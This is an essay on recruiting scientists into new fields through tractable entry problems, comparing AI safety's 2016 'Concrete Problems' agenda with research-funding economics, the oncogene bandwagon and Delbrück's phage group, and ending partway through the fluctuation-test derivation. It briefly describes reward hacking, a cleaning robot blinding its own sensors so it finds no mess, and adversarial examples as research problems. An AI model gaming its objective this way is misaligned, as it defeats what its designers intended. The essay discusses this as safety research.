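# Historical precedents for recruiting scientists into a new field through tractable problems

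## The bridge strategy in AI safety and how to compare it with history

New scientific fields take most of their first researchers from older ones. A bridge strategy tries to recruit these researchers by offering them a problem that both fields value and that they can attack with the skills they have. The problem they start with is the entry problem, and the larger question that recruiters want them to end up working on is the target question. In the 1940s, the physicist Max Delbrück brought other physicists into genetics through the study of viruses that infect bacteria. In 2004, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, attracted roboticists by offering a prize for a driverless car that could cross a stretch of desert. In 2016, a group of machine learning researchers proposed entry problems for AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing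 harm.

### A field that its neighbours thought speculative

AI safety is now a broad subject. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, covers assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems already in use, and preparing society for failures and misuse. In 2015 the subject was much smaller, and outsiders knew it mainly for the remote-sounding worry that a future system far more capable than people might pursue a badly specified goal very effectively. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) for taking the worry seriously.

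Few of the people worried about advanced AI worked in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky explained why the foundation Open Philanthropy meant to make the cause a priority. He noted that few staff at the handful of organisations working on the subject had experience in mainstream AI research. He also thought that the culture and institutions of machine learning gave researchers little incentive to engage with it.

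Some of those members were blunter. *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, reported that many prominent researchers found his views implausible, or a distraction from nearer benefits and moral dilemmas, at a time when AI could barely guide a robot to open a door. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex". Andrew Ng, chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars. He was still making the comparison in March 2016, as Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*. Although the comparison sounds mocking, the fuller version reproduced in the forum post *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ends with a reason: "it's just not productive to work on that right now." Ng was complaining that the problem was not tractable,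 where tractable means likely to give a recognised result within a few years, using skills and tools that researchers already have or can soon learn.

Journalists sometimes wrote as if every real AI researcher agreed with Ng, and the blog essay *AI Researchers On AI Risk* collected such claims to dispute them. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) later provided better evidence of researchers' views. It reports a survey, conducted in May and June 2016, of researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. The survey received 352 replies, 21 percent of those contacted. Asked about the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument for why highly advanced AI might pose a risk, 70 percent of those who answered thought it pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance. Yet 63 percent thought working on this problem now was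 less valuable than working on other problems in the field, and only about 8 percent thought it more valuable. Respondents had fewer citations and fewer years in the field than non-respondents, so the results are less informative about the most established researchers. Still, they fit Ng's remark, since many researchers objected more to the timing than to the worry itself.

### Five problems and a cleaning robot

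While that survey was still open, six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a list of problems limited to accidents. The paper defines accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge when designers specify the wrong objective, are not careful enough about the learning process or make other implementation errors. The researchers argued that accidents can be discussed without invoking superintelligence, and that invoking it can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions". They wanted problems "ready for experimentation today". Their running example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

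| Problem | Where things go wrong | What the robot might do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negative side effects | The objective leaves out things that matter | Knock over a vase because that way is faster |
| Reward hacking | The objective has a loophole | Disable its own vision so that it finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | The true objective is too expensive to check often | Throw away a stray phone because it cannot keep asking whose it is |
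| Safe exploration | The robot learns by trying things out | Put a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | Conditions differ from those in training | Use factory-strength chemicals in the office |

Distributional shift shows best why such a list might appeal to a machine learning researcher. It occurs when a model is trained on examples from one distribution, p₀, and then used on examples from another, p₁. If the mix of inputs x has changed but their relation to the correct answers y has not, so that p₀(y|x) = p₁(y|x), a known method can estimate the model's error on the new distribution without any new answers. It multiplies the error on each old example by p₁(x)/p₀(x), so that inputs more common in the new distribution count for more, and takes the average. Amodei and colleagues explain that this estimate has a huge or even infinite variance when the two distributions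 are far apart, and that a system relying on it may fail silently because nobody can test the assumption that the relation is unchanged. They then propose an experiment that a doctoral student in speech recognition could have started that week: train a leading speech recogniser on a standard dataset and make its stated confidence match its accuracy on noisy and accented speech.

Side effects were a harder place to start, because a newcomer first had to work out what to measure. To stop a robot from disturbing its surroundings, a designer might penalise the distance between the present state of the world and its initial state, but then the robot will resist every change, including changes that other people make. The designer might instead compare the robot's future with the one in which it does nothing, but suddenly doing nothing can cause harm if the robot is carrying a heavy box. Amodei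 and colleagues acknowledged that distributional shift and safe exploration already had a sizeable literature, while their ideas on side effects and reward hacking were exploratory. The problems that were easiest to enter were thus the ones that machine learning researchers were already studying.

Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, introduced the list of five problems on Google's research blog. He described most earlier discussion as very hypothetical and speculative, and the problems as "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems". OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), by Paul Christiano and Greg Brockman, was more open about recruitment. Christiano and Brockman wrote that many machine learning researchers had wondered how much safety research was possible at present, and they hoped the problems would inspire more people to work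 on it. From the safety side, Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, welcomed the paper as a milestone, relevant to both near-term and long-term safety.

Eight months later OpenAI proposed another candidate, adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has designed to make a machine learning model err. In a well-known demonstration, a small calculated change to a picture of a panda leads a model to label it a gibbon with high confidence. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) presents them as "a concrete problem in AI safety that can be addressed in the short term", and as hard enough to need a serious research effort. Ian Goodfellow and his co-authors explained how the attacks work and why the known defences fail, pointed readers to free software for attacking their own models, and invited machine learning researchers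 to work on the problem, at OpenAI if they wished.

Goodfellow and his co-authors linked adversarial examples to the target question by analogy. They wrote that people thinking about AI safety usually think about controlling systems much more intelligent than humans, but that adversarial examples show even simple algorithms already behaving in ways nobody intended. The analogy holds only at a very general level, because the altered panda requires an attacker, whereas a robot with a badly specified goal can misbehave without one. Amodei and colleagues had left malicious attacks out of their five problems and mentioned them under related topics. By early 2017 OpenAI was counting adversarial examples as AI safety, and the later record of adversarial robustness research is the closest thing to a test of the bridge strategy so far.

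### The argument and its weak joints

None of these texts contains the whole case for the strategy. Assembled from several, it runs like this:

1. Future AI systems may do great harm by acting in ways that their designers did not intend, and preventing this will take technical research.
2. That research needs people with machine learning skills, and too few of them are doing it.
3. Machine learning researchers take up problems that look tractable and leave alone those that look speculative.
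4. Some faults of present systems are tractable and are also small instances of the feared ones.
5. Work on the present faults will help with the feared ones, because the results carry over or because the people do.

Therefore, advocates of AI safety should offer machine learning researchers concrete problems in present systems.

Ng's remark and the reception of the list gave the third premise decent support. In the interview that Conn (2016) published as *Transcript*, Dario Amodei attributed sceptics' doubts to vagueness about how anyone would work on long-term risk, and said the list was warmly received because it offered problems on which "you can actually sit down and write a paper". For the fourth premise, he described Bostrom's scenarios as what side effects and reward hacking become in a system more powerful than humans.

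The strategy depends most on the fifth premise, which had the least support. Amodei hoped that work on problems open to experiment today would "start to shed light" on the later ones, and he trusted the cycle of test and correction to get there. Taylor et al. (2016), who came to the subject from the long-term side, set a condition that many results would fail: a solution must still apply to systems far more capable than today's. They considered a solution unsatisfactory if it works only because the system does not know a certain fact or cannot think of a certain strategy. An excellent patch for a present-day speech recogniser might therefore not qualify.

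Karnofsky did not rely on the results alone. He argued that work on near-term problems could also build the community that would eventually deal with the long-term ones, which would be hard to do "in the absence of concrete technical challenges". That community would exist even if the work itself proved useless. This argument withstands the objection about scaling, but it requires a new assumption, that people who came for the entry problem will leave it for something less tractable. He gave no evidence for that, and in 2016 there could hardly have been any.

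Amodei and colleagues relied less on the fifth premise than pure recruiters would, because they thought small accidents were worth preventing in themselves and feared that such accidents could erode public trust in AI. Others later made the same kind of offer. *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017) states that there is "no shortage of concrete research problems" for a familiar academic setting, and in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues listed four more problems as "ready for research", starting with robustness.

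### Recruitment, retention and redirection

"More people in AI safety" can describe different outcomes, and the argument slides easily from one to the next.

Recruitment means that researchers start work on the entry problem. Showing this requires dated records of individuals, such as someone who used to publish on speech recognition and began publishing on distributional shift after it was offered as an entry problem. A count of AI safety papers is not enough, because some authors will be relabelling, that is, giving existing work the name of a new field without changing its aims. The 2016 list makes recruitment and relabelling hard to tell apart because it included whole literatures that already existed. Amodei's own evidence was anecdotal. In Conn's transcript, he says that since he had joined OpenAI, a number of people had told him they wanted to work on these topics.

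Retention means that recruits stay in the new field after their first project. The evidence for it is in their third and fourth papers, their later jobs, and the subjects they give their students. Headcounts are weaker evidence. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the technical field has about 600 full-time staff, but its model assumes that each organisation has had its present number of staff since it was founded. The resulting estimate for 2015 is about 50 people, whereas a commenter who was around at the time remembered at most 30. A total also doesn't show who came from another discipline or who has left. Even recruits who stay for ten years may work only on the entry problem and never on the target question.

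Redirection is a lasting change in the questions a discipline treats as central. It shows in the share of papers at the main conferences that address the new questions, the posts departments advertise, what courses teach, and where grants go. Opinion surveys are a poor substitute for these measures because researchers can change their opinions without changing their work. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 54 percent of respondents in 2023 gave the importance of Russell's problem one of the two highest ratings, up from 39 percent in 2016, when the wording of the answers differed slightly. Over the same period, the share who wanted society to give safety research more priority rose from 48 to 70 percent. Yet respondents still did not, in general, think it more valuable to work on Russell's problem now than on other problems.

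Etzioni's case shows that a researcher can approve of an entry problem without being interested in the target question. Amodei quoted his response to the 2016 paper: "These are the right people asking the right questions." In 2018 the New York Times reported Etzioni telling an audience that worrying about superintelligence now was "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists. The blog post *The Need for ML Safety Researchers* quotes the report and calls for people to "bridge this gap" with concrete problems, including the 2016 list, which Etzioni had already approved of.

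Some of those involved may not have wanted redirection. Amodei said he did not much mind if even a large fraction of the field left the social effects of machine learning to others, as long as enough people attended to them. Karnofsky wanted leading researchers to play leading roles. A solid minority of specialists would satisfy Amodei but perhaps not Karnofsky.

### Choosing the cases

History might help to settle whether entry problems lead on to target questions. Karnofsky thought so, and listed among his foundation's current tasks a search for past cases in which philanthropists had helped technical fields to grow. Luke Muehlhauser later pursued this question in his case studies of young fields.

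The historical cases that come to mind are mostly successes. Imagine 100 attempts to start a field. In 80 of them, the founders offer newcomers a tractable problem, and 8 succeed. In the other 20, they don't, and 2 succeed. One attempt in ten succeeds either way, so offering a tractable problem makes no difference. But a historian who studied only the ten successes would find a tractable problem in eight of them and might conclude that it was why they succeeded.

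People make this mistake easily, even when they are on their guard. In the discussion under *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, one participant grants that it is hard to pick a reference class for AI safety, then compares the field with the Human Genome Project, CERN, the ITER fusion experiment and the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, and concludes that a few thousand talented people can make progress on a major technical problem. That is true, but the list includes only famous projects and leaves out efforts of the same size that achieved little, so it can't show how likely such progress is.

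Money and new instruments also make it hard to tell what drew scientists to a problem, because they often arrive together with it. In AI safety, money certainly did. The Future of Life Institute, with most of the money from Elon Musk, had already funded a three-year grant programme, and many strong academics applied. Karnofsky (2016), in a post also called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, recommended the new paper as a guide to the research that Open Philanthropy would be most excited to fund, and mentioned that four of its authors were friends and technical advisors of the foundation. A student who took up reward hacking in 2017 might not have known whether the clarity of the problem or the grants and jobs attracted them. The same uncertainty applies to older cases that involved a new microscope or a wartime budget, and fewer of the people involved are still alive to ask.

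We also can't observe what would have happened if no one had offered researchers tractable problems. AI systems became far more capable between 2016 and 2023, and some researchers would surely have turned to safety for that reason alone. Timing helps a little. If newcomers arrived before the funding or the more capable systems did, it is more likely that the problems drew them in.

Failures and partial successes are more informative than successes, and a comparison that omits them has little value. If a failed attempt had the same kind of entry problem as a successful one, the entry problem was not sufficient. If many researchers solved the entry problem and then left, the attempt shows recruitment without redirection, which a success cannot show. The most useful cases are similar in many respects but have different results. After his success with bacterial viruses, Delbrück tried to build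 a second community around a fungus, *Phycomyces*, and was much less successful. Because he was the recruiter both times, it is hard to attribute the difference to the recruiter.

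## What it costs a scientist to change problems

Recruiters like Delbrück depend on other scientists' willingness to leave a problem they know for a new one. In Physics Today's *The promises and perils of a mid career pivot*, the physicist Mark Raizen recalls how hard it was to stop working in an area where he had "inertia, funding, reputation, and knew the people in the field." He left anyway, first to study soft matter and the motion of particles in fluids over very short times, and later to produce isotopes for medicine. He had unrestricted money from an endowed chair, and the new work needed no expensive equipment. Raizen thinks the safe way to switch is to phase out the old area slowly while adding the new one. Most scientists have no endowed chair, and economists have tried to measure what it takes to get them to switch.

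### The price of a small change of direction

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, runs large open competitions in which scientists may propose almost anything related to health. It also sets aside money for calls on particular topics. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses these calls to estimate how far scientists will change direction for money. Each call is closer to some scientists' current work than to others', and some calls offer much more money than others. Who applies to each call therefore shows how scientists weigh money against the distance from their current work.

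Myers measured distance with the program the National Library of Medicine uses to find related articles. It gives two documents a high similarity score when both make heavy use of the same topics, and it gives rare topics more weight. He compared the text of each call with each scientist's earlier publications, which produced about 20.2 million scientist-call pairs. Scientists applied in about 1 in 1,800 of them.

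His model treats the expected payoff from applying, V, as depending on the similarity s between the call and the scientist's past work, the money on offer p, and the number of rivals the scientist expects. The rivals matter because a generous call also attracts more competitors. With their number held fixed, the exchange rate between money and distance is

(∂V/∂p) / (∂V/∂s),

or how much similarity a scientist will give up for a little more money. The answer is very little. According to the working paper's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), getting a scientist to move by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in funds, about $1 million extra per year.

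One standard deviation is a small enough change that an outsider might not notice it. Myers gives the example of a laboratory that has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A close next project would be a dengue vaccine, also in rhesus monkeys. A project one standard deviation further away, which is about average for NIH applicants, would be a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV, still in rhesus monkeys.

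In the raw data, the similarity of a scientist's work to a funding call also matters more than money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity has roughly 100 times as large an effect on applying as being at the 80th percentile. Interest in a call is thus concentrated among the few scientists who are already almost doing the work.

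The estimate may overstate the cost of switching itself. NIH staff told Myers that they use the calls partly to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where the agency has no active grants. If scientists avoid those areas for other reasons, some of the fourfold increase compensates them for working on an unattractive topic. Congress also influences the choice of topics and may favour diseases where the scientific opportunities are good, which would bias the estimate downwards. The estimate also doesn't separate the different obstacles to switching. A single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000, but specialised knowledge also limits which new ideas a scientist can find and judge, and some scientists like the work they already do. Myers adds that targeted grants may still be good value, because the scientists who pursue them tend to be more productive.

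For a recruiter with a limited budget, it may be much cheaper to offer scientists an entry problem close to their existing work than to pay them to move to a distant problem. But recruits who have settled into the entry problem will be reluctant to move again, because they have built up a new body of work and the target question may be far from it.

### What happens to those who move

Scientists who resist changing problems may be right to expect that their work would have less impact if they did. In *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology*, Ryan Hill and co-authors measured how far each new paper departs from its author's earlier work by comparing the journals that each cites. A paper scores 0 if it cites the same mix of journals as the earlier work and 1 if there is no overlap. Across millions of papers and patents, impact fell steeply as the score rose, a pattern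 they call the pivot penalty. It also appeared when an outside event such as the COVID-19 pandemic drew researchers into a new subject, so it can't be entirely due to people pivoting because their old work was going badly.

The referee who wrote The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1* (2025) of the paper was not fully convinced. The evaluation praises the paper's data and broad reach, but lists other possible explanations, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer, and considers the benefits of pivoting under-explored. Timing matters in a new field because work that has hardly any audience yet may be cited late or never, however good it is.

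Raizen's penalty came partly from lost reputation and contacts, but scientists can face a penalty for changing fields before they have much of either to lose. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that doctoral applicants face a penalty in admissions when they apply outside their original discipline. Among those who enrol, pivoters are less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work. The paper also gives suggestive evidence that recommendations can help, as the admissions penalty is about three quarters smaller when one of the applicant's recommenders publishes in the target discipline. A recruiter with standing in the new field can therefore offer applicants a useful recommendation, which a list of problems does not provide.

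Staying put can also hurt a scientist when a field is changing fast. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) reports that researchers who kept close to their earlier work lost impact during the rise of deep learning, the method of training neural networks with many layers. About four fifths of the penalty remained when the analysis ranked their papers only against others on the same topic in the same year, so unfashionable topics don't explain most of it. This is compatible with a penalty for moving too far, since a researcher can lose by jumping too far and also by standing still while everyone else moves. Recruiters into AI safety therefore had to compete with deep learning, where a machine learning researcher willing to change direction in 2016 could already see clear rewards.

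### Outsiders and the people already there

Established researchers can also make a field harder to enter, sometimes without doing anything. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied what happened in small areas of the life sciences after a leading figure died. From a pool of 12,935 elite scientists, they took the 452 who had died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. They defined subfields around the papers each scientist had led in the five years before death, using the same related-articles program as Myers. Then they compared the change in each subfield's output after the death with the change in similar subfields whose leading scientist was still alive.

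The star's collaborators published less in the subfield afterwards. The number of articles by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent on average, according to the working paper version of Azoulay and colleagues' study. The economists were surprised to find that scientists from other fields wrote the additional papers, rather than the star's rivals within the subfield. These papers drew on a different literature and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

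So some outsiders who could contribute had stayed away. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars had kept them out by controlling grants or journals. The prospect of challenging a famous scientist seems to have been enough to deter them. A star's collaborators could still keep newcomers out after the star's death, though, and fewer arrived where the collaborators were closely connected or had influence over funding and publication. The economists warn against extending the results to fields that are organised differently, such as pure mathematics or particle physics.

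A young field has an advantage here because it has few famous people a newcomer could offend. The advantage may not last, because the first successful recruits become the established figures that later recruits must face. According to the summary published with Azoulay and colleagues' working paper, outsiders often used ideas from elsewhere to tackle mainstream questions in the field. New people and methods can therefore enter a field without redirecting it to new questions.

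### Doable problems

Despite these costs, scientists sometimes change direction in large numbers, as cancer researchers did in the early 1980s when they took up the study of oncogenes. The sociologist Joan Fujimura interviewed them and watched them work at the time, and described the shift in *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988). According to oncogene theory, cancer arises when certain normal genes turn into cancer-causing ones. Many researchers found the theory elegant, but Fujimura argues that elegance alone would not have moved them, and that they took it up because it came with "doable" problems.

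In her account, a problem is doable only when three levels of work fit together. The experiment has to be possible with existing techniques. The laboratory has to have the staff, skills and equipment for it, or be able to get them cheaply. And there has to be demand for the result in the wider social world of funders, journals, employers and colleagues.

The first change was in the experiments scientists could do. Until the mid-1970s, molecular biologists worked mainly on simple organisms such as bacteria and viruses, and had no way to study human cancer at the level of DNA. Recombinant DNA methods, which let researchers cut, join and copy genes from different species, made this possible. By 1977 biologists had techniques for copying and reading the DNA of complex organisms, though at first only specialists could use them well.

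Standard methods then made the work feasible at the laboratory level. Walter Gilbert, who had helped invent a way to read DNA, described giving a gene to a student with no experience of sequencing. Within seven months the student had read about 1,000 bases, or letters, of the code, and six months later he had finished the rest of the small DNA molecule that carried the gene. In 1982 the Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory published a manual of recipes. Companies sold the enzymes. Oncogene researchers gave away their probes, the pieces of DNA that pick out a particular gene. One laboratory had so many requests that a technician worked on them full time, until it handed its stocks to a non-profit collection. Fujimura calls the result a package of theory and methods, which other laboratories could adopt without reorganising everything they did.

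Scientists took up oncogene research for different reasons. One senior investigator had spent years studying how radiation makes cells cancerous. He sent a student to a nearby laboratory to learn recombinant DNA methods so that they could test whether radiation acts by altering oncogenes, which gave him a new way to study his old question. Molecular biologists, by contrast, were drawn to a new question, because oncogenes gave them their first way to study human cancer. Tumour virologists, who studied viruses that cause cancer, were also under pressure to move. A committee had severely criticised their federal programme in 1974, and the National Cancer Institute broke it up in 1980. Oncogenes let them apply their existing skills to a subject that funders still liked.

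The third level shows in the grants. In 1983 the NIH counted 54 oncogene projects worth $5.5 million; in 1987 it counted 648, worth $103.2 million. Some of that growth may be relabelling, because the agency had only created the category in 1983 and applicants soon learned which word to use. But there are other signs of real change. The Memorial Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center in New York moved its emphasis from immunology to molecular biology and replaced its leadership to match. The head of the National Cancer Institute said the institute had cut chemotherapy by about 30 percent in six years. At least over the few years that Fujimura could observe, institutions were redirecting posts and money to the new questions.

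Some recruits came for reasons other than the science. A graduate student in immunology switched after his professor told him, "There's the funding, go for it." By 1984, Fujimura writes, people were joining mainly because others had already joined. She also records a senior investigator's complaint that young scientists who need quick data for a grant application avoid the fundamental problems and add a little to a "well-plowed field". One oncogene researcher said the next step was always obvious: find the protein, copy its gene, read the sequence. He added that this "may not solve the cancer problem, but it will give some information." His next experiment was doable, but the target question of how to cure cancer was no more doable than before.

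### The decision in numbers

A small calculation makes the difficulty clearer. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose a researcher is choosing what to do for the next four years. Each year of work on a problem gives a publishable result with probability p. A result is worth a to her career, and a year without one costs her 2, because her next grant application will look weaker. If she has to retrain for r years first, she produces nothing in that time. The value of an option is then

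V = (4 − r) × [p × a − (1 − p) × 2].

She can stay with her old problem, go straight to the target question, or take up an entry problem.

| Option | Retraining (r) | Chance of a result each year (p) | Value of a result (a) | Total (V) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old problem | 0 years | 0.6 | 10 | 20.8 |
| Target question | 2 years | 0.1 | 30 | 2.4 |
| Entry problem | 0.5 years | 0.6 | 12 | 22.4 |

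The scientist won't go straight to the target question, even though a result there would be worth three times as much as one in her own field. But she would do slightly better by taking the entry problem than by staying where she is.

It does so by changing three terms, which correspond roughly to Fujimura's three levels. Because the experiment is feasible, p is as high as in her old field. Because her skills and equipment mostly carry over, r is only half a year. A good course or manual can shorten it further, as the summer course on bacterial viruses did for the physicists Delbrück recruited. And a is a little higher than before because scientists in both fields value the result. If only those in the new field valued it, and a result were worth 8 to her, the total would be 14 and she would stay where she was. A prize or a special grant could make up the difference, but judging by Myers's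 estimates, it would have to be large.

Four years later she has done well on the entry problem and must choose again. She no longer needs to retrain for it, so another four years there are worth 25.6. Suppose she has also learned enough about the target question that she needs only one more year of retraining for it, and her yearly chance of a result has doubled to 0.2. The target question is then worth 13.2, more than five times what it was when she began. The entry problem is still worth almost twice as much, so she stays with it.

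Making entry easier has therefore recruited the scientist without bringing her to the target question, because she is free to stay on the entry problem. The better that problem is, the more she gives up by leaving it. For the target question to match the entry problem's total of 25.6, her yearly chance of a result on it would have to rise to about one in three, or the value of a result to about 51. A secure job that removed the penalty for failure would help, but it would raise the target question's total only to 18.

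When the entry problem stops yielding results, the scientist returns to her old field rather than moving on to the target question. The target question becomes better than the entry problem once the entry problem's yearly chance of a result falls below about 0.38, but her old field is better still. Four years on her old problem are worth 20.8 if she has kept her skills, and 15.6 even if she needs a year to catch up.

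The model leaves out a lot, most obviously that the scientist may come to care about the target question for its own sake. Someone who values a result there at 60, whatever her colleagues think, will move to that question as soon as she has the skills. Entry problems might therefore work partly by helping the field find such people among the many who come to publish papers. This would be a reasonable strategy, but its success would depend on how many such people there are and whether anyone talks to them about the target question after they arrive.

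### Problems, jobs and prestige

Colleagues' opinions can change too, and the career value of a result changes with them. Sociologists have studied how groups of scientists bring about such changes. *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (Frickel and Gross, 2005) describes these groups as something like political movements. They make an organised effort to change what a field studies or how it works, against the expectations of many people in it. The paper's four propositions on when these efforts succeed appear in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014), an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI.

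The first proposition is that a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status people are dissatisfied with the main tendencies of their field. The second is that it does better with access to resources, including research money, jobs, rare equipment and prestige. Neither depends on having a tractable problem. The third concerns places where members can have sustained contact with potential recruits, such as a laboratory or a summer school. Good problems give people something to do there, but someone still has to pay for the room and the teachers. The fourth, the only one mainly about ideas, is that members must frame what they want in terms that match the concerns of people already in the field.

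An entry problem can meet the fourth condition, resonance with researchers' existing concerns. Amodei and colleagues met it in 2016 by describing safety in terms of reward functions and test distributions, which machine learning researchers already cared about. But resonance is a weaker requirement than tractability, since a problem can match people's concerns and still be too hard to start on. Fujimura's account is more exact about tractability.

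The first two conditions affect terms that the entry problem did not change. If respected scientists begin to say that the target question matters, and hiring committees listen, a result on that question becomes worth more to a scientist who doesn't personally care about it. In the invented example, raising that value from 30 to 60 brings the total for the target question to 31.2, which is enough to make the researcher move. Frickel made the general point to Muehlhauser that new ideas are "necessary but insufficient", and that the ideas that win have champions who build networks and alliances.

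The theory is a starting point, because its propositions come from a varied set of cases rather than a systematic sample. Frickel told Muehlhauser that case studies alone reveal little about the wider conditions in which movements arise, and asked for explicit comparisons between disciplines and countries. The oncogene case shows why such comparisons are needed. Its leaders had prestige, doable problems and the support of the National Cancer Institute. They held annual meetings from 1984 and framed their theory as an explanation of everyone else's results. Because every condition was present at once, we can't tell from this case which ones a recruiter could have done without.

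## The phage group: one organism and a summer course

The phage group started with far less than the oncogene researchers had. At the end of 1940 it consisted of two recent immigrants to the United States, Max Delbrück and Salvador Luria, who hoped to learn what a gene is by studying bacteriophages (phages), the viruses that infect bacteria. In 1953 a former student of Luria's, James Watson, worked out the structure of DNA with Francis Crick. Molecular biology, the study of life through its large molecules, soon became one of the most admired fields of science. Many of the scientists involved believed the phage group had led fairly directly to that success, but historians have been much less sure.

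### Why a physicist chose a virus

Delbrück took his doctorate in theoretical physics at Göttingen in 1930, when quantum mechanics was new. In Copenhagen he came across Niels Bohr's speculation that ideas from quantum mechanics might apply to biology. Physicists had recently had to accept that light behaves like a wave in some experiments and a stream of particles in others. According to *Delbruck*, a profile that Caltech's magazine Engineering and Science ran when he won a Nobel Prize in 1969, he took up biology expecting that it might reveal equally radical principles.

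From 1934 Max Delbrück met with a few physicists and biologists in Berlin, mostly at his mother's house, and with two of them he wrote a paper that treated the gene as a problem in physics. In 1937 the Rockefeller Foundation paid for him to go to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), where he meant to work on fruit fly genetics. He came to phage through a chance conversation there, according to *Deep Reads*, an essay on books about the history of molecular genetics.

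Phage appealed to scientists interested in the gene because the main puzzle about genes was how they are copied, and a phage does little except get itself copied. One particle infects a bacterium, and half an hour later the cell bursts and releases about 200 new ones. Explaining how a phage multiplies (the entry problem) would therefore go a long way towards explaining what a gene is (the target question).

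Phages also suited the skills of a physicist. They are too small to see under a light microscope, but an experimenter can count them because each particle leaves a clear spot in a layer of bacteria on a plate. Bacteria that survive an attack are also easy to count, since each grows into a visible colony overnight. The work requires only broth, plates and an incubator, and very little knowledge of zoology. It is fast because the bacteria divide every 19 minutes in broth. Since one plate can hold more than a hundred million bacteria, an experimenter can find extremely rare events and apply statistics to them.

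Delbrück worked with Emory Ellis, who was already growing phages at Caltech, to measure how the number of particles rises after infection. He then worked out how to compare the yields of individual cells. The National Academy of Sciences' *Vanderbilt University and the Phage Group* (1993), a chapter of its memoir of Delbrück, quotes the electron microscopist Thomas Anderson, who remembered the papers from this work as a "little green island of logic in the mud-flat of conflicting reports". Anderson joined the work soon afterwards.

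Luria was an Italian doctor who had specialised in radiology and dabbled in physics in Rome. Genes to Genomes' *Luria Delbruck jackpots and epiphanies* recounts that he read Delbrück's paper on the gene there. The two men met over dinner in Philadelphia in late 1940. Luria recalled that the talk was mostly in German, mostly about theoretical physics and "mostly above my head". They then spent two days growing phages in his New York laboratory. Both were citizens of enemy countries, and they had the subject almost to themselves while other scientists did war research.

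### The fluctuation test

Their best-known experiment settled an old question about how bacteria become resistant to phage. When phages attack a culture, the cloudy liquid clears within hours as the bacteria die. Later it often turns cloudy again, because a few resistant bacteria have multiplied. Félix d'Herelle, one of the discoverers of phage, thought contact with the virus made these bacteria resistant. Others thought they had become resistant by chance mutation before the virus arrived.

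The answer mattered because many biologists doubted that bacteria had genes at all. Robbins (2001) lists their reasons in an introduction to a reprint of Luria and Delbrück's paper: bacteria seemed to have no sex, nobody could see their chromosomes, and they appeared to pass on characteristics acquired during life. If resistance came from mutation, the last reason would be much weaker, and geneticists could study bacteria as they studied flies.

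Experimenters can find a resistant bacterium only by adding phage, which makes it impossible to tell whether the bacterium was resistant beforehand. Testing its descendants doesn't help, because they would be resistant under both hypotheses. Luria tried to measure whether the proportion of resistant bacteria rises as a culture grows, as it should if mutants keep appearing and multiplying. His counts varied so much from day to day that they seemed useless.

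In February 1943, at a faculty dance at Indiana University, Luria watched a colleague feed dimes into a slot machine, lose most of them and then hit the jackpot. It occurred to him that mutation should produce jackpots too, and that the large variation in his counts might be the evidence he was looking for. He wrote to Delbrück, who supplied the mathematics within about two weeks. *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance* (Luria and Delbrück, 1943) compared what the two hypotheses predict for many separate cultures, each grown from a small number of bacteria.

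On the hypothesis of acquired immunity, nothing relevant happens until the phage arrives. Each of the N bacteria in a culture then has the same small chance p of surviving, whatever happens to its relatives. The average number of survivors is Np. The variance, which is the average squared distance from that mean, is Np(1 − p), and this is almost exactly Np when p is tiny. The counts should follow the Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for rare independent events, in which

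variance = mean.

Under the mutation hypothesis, the number of resistant bacteria in a culture depends on when the mutations occurred. A bacterium that mutates just before the test leaves one or two resistant cells, while one that mutates ten generations earlier leaves about a thousand. Early mutations are rare because the culture contains few bacteria at that stage, but each one greatly increases the final number of resistant cells.

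1. Measure time in units during which the culture grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. If the culture ends with N bacteria, then at a time τ before the test it had Ne^(−τ).
2. Let a be the chance that a bacterium mutates in one unit of time. In a short interval dτ, the expected number of mutations is aNe^(−τ)dτ. Mutations are rare and independent, so the variance of their number is the same.
3. Each mutant has grown into a family of e^τ resistant bacteria by the time of the test. The interval therefore adds e^τ × aNe^(−τ)dτ = aN dτ to the mean. Every interval adds the same amount, since the large families are rare in exactly the proportion that they are large.
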